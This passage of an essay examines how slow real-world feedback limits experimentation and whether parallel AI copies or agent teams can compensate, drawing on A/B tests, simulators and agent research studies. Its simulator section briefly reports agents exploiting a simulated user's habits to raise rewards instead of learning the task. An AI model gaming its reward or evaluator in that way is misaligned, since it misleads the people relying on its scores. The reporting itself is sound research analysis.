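Learning only from the results that have arrived so far also biases the search towards outcomes that arrive quickly. In *DORA* (2026), fresh answers were right 58.9% of the time and answers one update old only 55.6%. Hard problems need longer answers, which finish later, so the gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that dropping surplus answers to avoid waiting can skew training towards short, easy examples. Similarly, after one month a subscription company knows which customers cancelled at once, but not which will cancel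 in the third month.

### Using an early signal

A proxy can shorten every round, but early effects sometimes reverse. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (Schamroth, Gat Kahlon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test at the advertising company Perion, which added display advertisements to its search page for about 98,000 users. After 14 days, these users had brought in 2.2% more revenue each than a similar group without the advertisements. The company declared the advertisements the winner and began building them into the page, but kept tracking both groups. After 90 days, the users who saw advertisements had brought in 2.0% less. They had clicked on the advertisements at first, but more of them had then stopped using the page.

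Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Schamroth and colleagues re-examined 123 of Perion's experiments, using the results after 60 days to judge which decision was right. An ordinary test after 14 days gave the right decision in 112 of them, and extending each group's trend into the future raised this to 119. Some of the errors were missed improvements rather than harmful choices.

An error that is rare in a single decision can still build up over many rounds, because each round pushes further in the direction the proxy favours. Suppose that each week a company adds one more daily notification to its app, for as long as this increases visits in the first week. The gains per 100 users, compared with sending no notifications, are as follows:

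| Notifications per day | Extra visits in the first week | Extra weekly visits after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 35 | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 |

Each notification loses the company six visits in the long run because some users get annoyed and leave, but this loss doesn't appear in the first week. Every round therefore looks like a success until the company tries a seventh notification. Stopping after three rounds would have given the best long-term result, and six rounds leave the company where it started. The company reaches six notifications before the first three-month result arrives, and that result is favourable because it covers only one notification.

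Occasional long tests can correct the proxy. If the company had also given four groups zero, two, four and six notifications for three months, it would have measured gains of 0, 8, 8 and 0, which suggest a peak at about three notifications.

Meta uses a method of this kind. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) explains that online tests at Meta often need weeks because effects change over time. In one test of a content retrieval system, the best of three versions on the first day was no longer the best a week later.

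Their method runs one long experiment and a series of short ones at the same time, on separate groups of users. The long experiment tests a spread of settings for about two weeks. The short ones, usually lasting two or three days each, test settings that a statistical model predicts will do well in the long run. The model is a Gaussian process, which estimates the score of an untested setting from the scores of similar ones, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It also estimates how short-term and long-term results are related by comparing them across the settings. After each short experiment, the method uses the model to choose the next settings to try.

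The whole search takes as long as one long experiment. If it includes four short experiments, which is common at Meta, it is four times as fast as running four long ones in sequence. Feng and colleagues report that the method cut the time spent on experiments by more than 60% and has led to over 30 major product launches a year. They also compared it with a search that used only short experiments, in simulations based on video playback, content retrieval and Instagram's ranking system. Given the same 20 days and the same number of settings running at once, the combined method found settings with better long-term results.

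The method depends on early and late effects being related in a similar way across the settings. Feng and colleagues found that adding poor proxies could make predictions worse than using no proxy at all, so they built a second model that gives unhelpful proxies little weight. Short experiments can also affect one another, because a user may still be reacting to last week's version. Meta randomly reassigns users for each new experiment, which spreads these after-effects evenly across the new groups, so they add noise to the results instead of bias.

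The method would be harder to use for a three-month outcome, because the long experiment would have to run for three months and the short ones would have few long-term results to guide them until it was nearly over. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, show that accepting some bias to reduce noise can be worthwhile even over many experiments, although the bias may accumulate.

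### Testing many settings in each round

A company that can't shorten its rounds can test more options in each one. Facebook (2018), now Meta, reported that its online tests often took a week or longer, so its engineers tested up to 50 combinations of settings at once. They used the same kind of statistical model to choose each batch and routinely tuned up to 20 settings together.

In one case, they adjusted seven settings of the software that runs Facebook's web servers, to use less processing power without using more memory. They tested 100 combinations. The first 30 were random, and the model chose the rest. At a week each, 100 tests would take almost two years in sequence, but only two weeks in batches of 50. The settings they found became the software's defaults.

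A few large batches can be enough here because small changes to the settings usually have small effects on the average user, so each test also gives information about similar combinations. Feng and colleagues put the usual number of rounds at two to four, with 8 to 64 versions in each. This approach is now routine at Meta, which says thousands of its developers use Ax, its software for such searches, including for problems with hundreds of settings.

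Extra rounds can even hurt when early results are misleading. In *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation*, Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built 241 simulated problems from 78 real experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS, where effects varied a lot from day to day. Each search had ten batches of 100 users. Methods that moved users towards the versions that were ahead often did worse than dividing users equally throughout, because they relied too much on temporary leads. A method that planned for the remaining batches beat equal division in only 60.5% of the problems, and a leading bandit method did so in only 51.8%.

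### Simulating the outcome

A simulator replaces a slow round of real-world testing with a fast one on a computer. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the e-commerce company Shopify built to test the design of online shops. AI agents browse two versions of a shop as if they were customers, and the test takes less than an hour instead of weeks. When checked against results from real buyers, the simulation correctly predicted 77% of the time whether a change would make people add more or fewer items to their baskets.

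That is accurate enough to make a useful filter. Suppose a company has 300 ideas, of which a third are improvements, as at Microsoft, and the simulator is right 77% of the time about good and bad ideas alike. Then 77 of the 100 good ideas and 46 of the 200 bad ones will pass. The company can run live tests on those 123 ideas instead of all 300, and 63% of the ideas it tests will be improvements.

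More simulated customers would not necessarily make the filter better. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that A/B tests on simulated people measure a change's effect on those simulated people, which may differ from its effect on real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, objected less when something went wrong and often gave higher ratings.

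The simulator's errors matter more when a search runs inside it for many rounds, because the search will find and use any mistake that raises the score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls this simulator exploitation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports signs of this in agents trained with a simulated user. The agents' rewards rose faster and higher when the user's replies were very predictable, which the researchers attributed to the agents learning the simulated user's habits rather than the task. More varied replies reduced the problem.

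*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports a severe case. Singh trained control policies to walk inside a simulator, a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, and then tested them in a separate physics program. In that program, the policies from every simulator Singh had trained from scratch fell or stood still. The original recordings of the robot contain no falls, so a simulator trained on them has little basis for predicting one.

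More accurate predictions did not reliably lead to better policies. Singh gave 18 copies of a published simulator a little extra training on data from the physics program. All 18 then predicted the robot's movements better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original had produced policies that could walk. The experiment shows how badly two simulators can disagree, but it doesn't show how a real robot would have behaved, because Singh didn't use one.

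Tests on real equipment can go just as badly. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), agents trained in simulation scored below 0.03 on a normalized scale when controlling a real system, which the researchers call a near-complete failure.

One remedy is to look for simulator errors that a policy would benefit from. Dann and colleagues train the simulator against an opponent that searches for these errors, then collect more real data where it finds them. In their experiments, this cut the prediction error in the parts that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible real performance. A company that does this still needs some slow rounds of real-world testing, but far fewer than if it tested every candidate that way.

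### Outcomes that happen once

Parallel deployment requires that many trials be possible. A campaign can split a million voters into two groups, send each group a different version of a leaflet, and compare turnout, because national events affect both groups equally. But it can't hold the same election twice to compare two candidates.

Even the leaflet result may not carry over to the next election. Suppose the leaflet's effect varies between elections with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Testing it on a million voters in a single election would still leave an error of about 2 points in the estimate of its average effect across elections. Halving that error takes four elections, which span 12 years if there is one every four years. Local elections held on the same day can provide more trials, but national events make their results similar.

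### Trials that share a market

Trials can also change each other's results. Suppose 1,000 people want the 100 tickets on a resale site, and the company gives half of them a faster checkout that makes them twice as likely as the others to get each ticket. Those users buy about 67 tickets and the others buy about 33, so the faster checkout appears to double purchases. If the company then gives it to everyone, it still sells 100 tickets. A larger test with the same shortage would reduce random error but would not correct this mistake.

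The company can avoid this by treating each city as one trial, if people rarely buy tickets in other cities. A million users in 50 cities then provide only 50 trials. If sales growth varies between cities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, comparing 25 cities with the other 25 gives a typical error of 2.8 points. Each round may also have to last longer, because a marketplace can take a long time to settle after a change, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes.

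### People who adapt

Users also change their behaviour in response to a product. They may try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest, or dislike it until they learn to use it. A company can wait for these effects to settle, but its users' needs may change in the meantime.

Suppose the best value of a setting moves by about one unit a month in an unpredictable direction, and a company's loss equals the square of the setting's distance from that value. If the company chooses the setting using results that are one month old, its average loss is 1. If the results are three months old, its average loss is 3. Faster feedback can reduce this loss, but adding users can't, because these figures already assume the company has enough users to measure the old best value perfectly.

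When a company releases a new spam filter, spammers deliberately change their messages until some get through, like the opponent who changes the payoffs in a bandit problem. If the company needs a month to learn which messages its filter missed, a million more examples will mostly be spam that spammers have stopped sending.

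## Could millions of AI copies make up for slow feedback from the world?

While a company waits three months for an outcome, millions of AI copies could do a great deal of thinking for it. They could also try things in many places at once. Three writers have quite different views on how much this would help.

### Merging what every copy learns

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes how an AI company might learn from its deployed copies by the end of 2027. Each copy works for a week alongside a person, who then gives it a thumbs up or thumbs down. If it gets a thumbs up, the company trains the shared model on what that copy learned, for example by training the model to make the same predictions without a record of the week's work as it makes with one. Every copy then starts the next week with lessons from all the others.

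Merging makes rare experiences useful. If something instructive happens once in 10,000 weeks of work, a single copy would take about 190 years on average to see it, while a million copies would together see it about 100 times in the first week.

The plan still works in rounds. Patel expects each update to improve the model at tasks close to those it can already do, so the copies can get useful experience from slightly harder tasks the following week. A million copies would get 52 such rounds a year, the same as a thousand copies.

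Patel also argues that many skills can't be practised in thousands of identical attempts. AI systems have learned coding quickly because a developer can give a thousand agents the same software project and compare the results. But they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of websites, but they can't replay a court case or an election, whose results may take months or years. Patel concludes that AI systems need to learn from far fewer examples. He estimates that in training they learn about a millionth as efficiently as a human.

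Learning is easier when attempts are identical, but it is also possible when they differ. Suppose a certain style of argument raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. AI copies can't argue one case twice, but they could use the style in 1,600 randomly chosen cases and avoid it in another 1,600. The typical error in the measured difference in win rates would be 1.8 percentage points, compared with a true difference of 5. This works where thousands of comparable cases exist, but they don't exist for Patel's example of building a space launch company.

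Some lessons are also useful in only one place. Patel points out that Cursor Tab learns the same thing from all its users. An assistant at a particular company has to learn how that company works, and copies elsewhere can't help it much. The company's own sessions provide too little data for current training methods.

### Why Reed expects slow progress

Reed thinks learning from fewer examples won't solve the problem, because for most tasks hardly any examples exist. The internet has an enormous amount of finished code, but its material on negotiating or raising money is mostly commentary and advice. An AI system that reads all of that material still hasn't seen the steps of the task.

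He also doubts that AI systems could produce the missing practice for themselves. They would need to know whether they were improving, and tests are a poor guide to that. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

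Reed's best argument for serial time concerns markets. Nobody can know exactly how customers and competitors will react to a product until someone sells it, and their reactions change what the next product should be. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players ruin it within minutes.

If that example had a million AI players and enough human opponents, the AIs could play all their games in the same twelve hours and learn how people respond to thousands of different openings. Testing the improved strategies against people would take another twelve hours, but five rounds would still take less than three days. In a market where customers take a year to react, five rounds would take five years. Reed's argument is therefore strongest where people react slowly and each new strategy provokes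 different reactions.

### A ceiling on useful research effort

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) asks how much research effort a field can use at once. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

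The usual models of economic growth have no such limit. Suppose the pace of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A million times as many researchers would then make progress 1,000 times as fast, and a trillion times as many would make it a million times as fast. Trammell adds a ceiling that depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results:

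useful research effort = the smaller of research inputs and the ceiling

If today's tools can support only 10,000 times the original effort, progress in the example can't go faster than 100 times its original pace, no matter how many more researchers join.

Better technology can raise the ceiling. Once AI does all AI research, improvements in AI also add researchers, and the outcome depends on whether the ceiling keeps up with the growing number of researchers. Trammell describes three cases.

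| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The usual models hold, including any explosion they predict |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology itself improves | It still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may speed up, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies. He thinks the ceiling has rarely mattered because fields ran short of researchers before reaching it, so historical growth rates are poor evidence of how high it is. AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. He expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but perhaps only once.

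In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, or growth that accelerates without limit. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But automating a task doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for its results, and Trammell argues that forecasters' models have so far left out the limits of parallel work.

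Patel, Reed and Trammell all think real experiments and outcomes matter. They differ mainly over how much a million copies can learn from one round and whether better reasoning could make later rounds unnecessary. Recent experiments with AI agents provide some evidence on both questions.

### Do the copies' lessons add up?

Copies don't need to learn from one another if they work on separate problems. In October 2026 OpenAI ran a model on about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with one prompt each. No problem depended on the answer to another, so with enough computers the company could have started them all at once. Mathematicians and software can also check a proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world.

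Many copies working on the same problem may all find the same things, and candidates that resemble one another add less to a search. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents based on 18 AI models tried to train NanoGPT, a small language model, in as few steps as possible. They made 153 separate attempts without internet access, some lasting more than a week. Almost all the models, including ones from different companies, found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method.

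Sharing results can help agents avoid repeating work. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested this on 30 past machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own GPU, the type of processor used to train AI models. The scores below are the average percentage of other entries the system beat.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, no sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
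| 4 GPUs, sharing | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs, sharing | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight agents that kept starting from scratch improved quickly at first but finished about level with a single agent that built on its own earlier work. When the eight could build on one another's solutions, they finished more than ten points higher. Four agents were enough to get most of that benefit, since doubling the number to eight made no clear difference after 24 hours.

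These results also show that running several agents in parallel can replace a longer run by one agent quite well at a small scale. Eight sharing agents scored 59.9 after three hours, while one agent scored 56.8 after 24 hours with the same total GPU time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the group reached about the same score in an eighth of the time.

*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a similar advantage for agents that divided up the work. The agents formed separate teams to work on a small language model's design, training method and training schedule. They made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent made none in 100. One of the seven only remeasured the starting point, but the others came from several areas, which is consistent with the teams not duplicating each other's work.

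### Do experiments have to wait for each other?

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* program lets an AI agent improve a small language model without human help. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model improves, and tries again. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy designed it for one agent following a single path but wants future versions to have many agents exploring in parallel.

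SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on computer clusters, gave the agent 16 GPUs instead of one. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 produced valid results. It cut the model's prediction error from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte, for under $300 in total.

The extra GPUs changed how the agent searched. It usually ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time, which let it test combinations of settings. In one batch it tried six model widths and found that wider models did better, up to a point. A serial agent might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no improvement and moved on.

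SkyPilot estimates, from a simulation rather than an actual run, that a single GPU would have taken about 72 hours to reach the same result, nine times as long. The cluster also ran nine times as many experiments per hour, so SkyPilot seems to have assumed that a serial agent would need just as many experiments. A serial agent might need fewer, because it can use every result before choosing its next experiment, or more if it missed useful combinations.

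Even with 16 GPUs, the search took roughly 80 batches, which was practical because each took only a few minutes. If each batch had taken a week to score, the same search would have lasted about a year and a half. But the first 200 experiments produced three quarters of the improvement, so the agent could have stopped early and kept most of the benefit.

Physical experiments can also run in parallel. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each of several agents controls its own robot, and the agents share code that works. The robots' tasks reset automatically, so the agents can repeat them much as they would a coding task. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. But each additional simultaneous trial requires another robot, which is harder to copy than an agent.

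Prime Intellect's attempts suggest that longer searches can find improvements that one-day searches would miss. Claude Fable 5's best attempt reduced the number of training steps from 3,290 to 3,010 in the first 24 hours, and to 2,726 after 8.7 days. Two attempts by the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart. If results follow a normal distribution, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 48 steps. The best of a million one-day attempts would beat the average by only about 230 steps, while continuing Fable's best attempt after the first day saved another 284.

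Prime Intellect generally continued only the most promising attempts, so this attempt may have improved more than most. A million copies could also do better than this estimate if they pooled their results.

Some later improvements depended on earlier ones. Prime Intellect reports that Claude Opus 5 changed other parts of the training method and then set a new record by retuning a setting. Kimi K3 removed two features that had produced its previous record, because a new technique had made them useless. Agents working in parallel could have tested these combinations sooner, but only if they had known which ones to try.

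Researchers at AI companies have also considered how much waiting would remain if AI did all their work. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading companies imagined replacing every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would provide 900 times as much thinking. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast.

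Most of the five interviewees thought that the time and computing power needed for experiments would be the main limit. By Amdahl's law, if 900 times as much thinking gives a twofold speed-up, about half the work doesn't speed up, while a twentyfold speed-up puts that share at about 5%. The interviews took place in March 2024, and the sample is small and probably unrepresentative because the interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks.

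Smaller experiments are one way around this limit, but the researchers disagreed about how much they would help. Some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. One interviewee thought that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3, might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. Thousands of copies running experiments on small models could therefore reject a technique that would work in a large one.

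### Can better reasoning save rounds?

The first-error lock shows how valuable good guesses can be. Random guessing opens a 300-digit lock in about 150 rounds of one trial each. A searcher that guesses each digit correctly 90% of the time would need about 30 rounds, the same as random guessing with 1,024 trials per round. At 99% accuracy it would need about four, which random guessing could match only with more than 10^22 trials per round.

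Better reasoning could therefore help far more than extra copies, if AI systems can reason well about the problem. Prime Intellect's comparison suggests that the quality of reasoning matters a great deal. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led the other models whether all had equal time or equal numbers of experiments. They ran more careful tests and revisited ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the training method. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

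A stronger model can also achieve more with much less computing. In May 2026, two agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). They used about 14,000 GPU-hours, and the better one got down to 2,930 steps. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps using less than 1,700 GPU-hours. Some of the difference may come from Fable 5's knowledge of more recent research, but it had no internet access during the test.

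Reasoning sometimes gave the wrong answer, though. Kimi K3 used a simple numerical model to improve one calculation in the training method, and the result was nearly perfect in that model. But when it trained NanoGPT with the new calculation, the prediction error was slightly higher than before. Kimi K3 could run this test quickly, whereas a company that had to wait three months for feedback might have built on the mistake in the meantime.

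Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much AI could gain by choosing better experiments. One argued that people are already good at this and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could be. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so a system that could identify them might save a lot of time. The NanoGPT results somewhat support the second view, because the models found similar ideas but differed widely in how much they gained from testing them.

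Patel suggests that AI systems could also practise in simulations they build themselves, which he calls dreaming. He cites EfficientZero, a program that can beat a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game after each has played for two hours. It simulates dozens of games for every step it takes in the real one. A simulation of a market would have to predict how people react to something new, which Reed thinks nobody can know in advance. Such a simulation could still save real rounds by ruling out clearly bad plans.

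### The experiment Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same research problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools make larger groups useful.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave groups of up to 100 agents twelve hours to work on problems such as writing faster GPU code and putting a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. A program scored every attempt. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams that shared notes on a forum.

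Adding more agents that worked alone soon made little difference. Across the 12 tasks, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Scores initially rose with team size, but on all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Splitting 100 agents into ten teams and keeping the best team's result scored 8% to 30% higher than using a single team of 100.

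Sharing helped small teams because agents could build on each other's discoveries. On the proof task, the best of ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best of 100 agents working alone scored 19.0. But agents also copied one another quickly. In one run, six of eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think this copying makes a large team settle on one approach too early.

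More time was not always better than more agents. On one task, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing notes for six hours each, the same total time, raised the average by 5.4 points. Extra serial time helps only if the agent has new ideas to try, and this agent used a much smaller model than those that led Prime Intellect's test.

In Trammell's terms, a single team reached its ceiling somewhere below 100 agents, and a better way of organizing the agents raised it. But when Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work, the teams did worse than agents working alone on all three tasks they compared, because the workers had to wait for the manager. The ceiling for large teams is uncertain, since the researchers ran each large team size only one to five times per task. A better forum might also have made more agents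 useful, because in the largest teams the forum's index listed only new and unread posts.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, has run agents on NanoGPT, but it varied spending rather than the number of agents working together. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. In its early results, people became more cost-effective than the agents at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000.

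None of these experiments directly tests whether extra copies can make up for slow feedback, because the agents could get new scores within minutes or hours. Researchers could test this by giving 100 agents twelve hours but releasing scores only once an hour, which would allow twelve rounds, and comparing them with ten agents that have the same twelve hours but get every score immediately. Repeating this with larger groups and longer delays would show how many extra agents it takes to replace each lost round, and at what point adding more stops helping.
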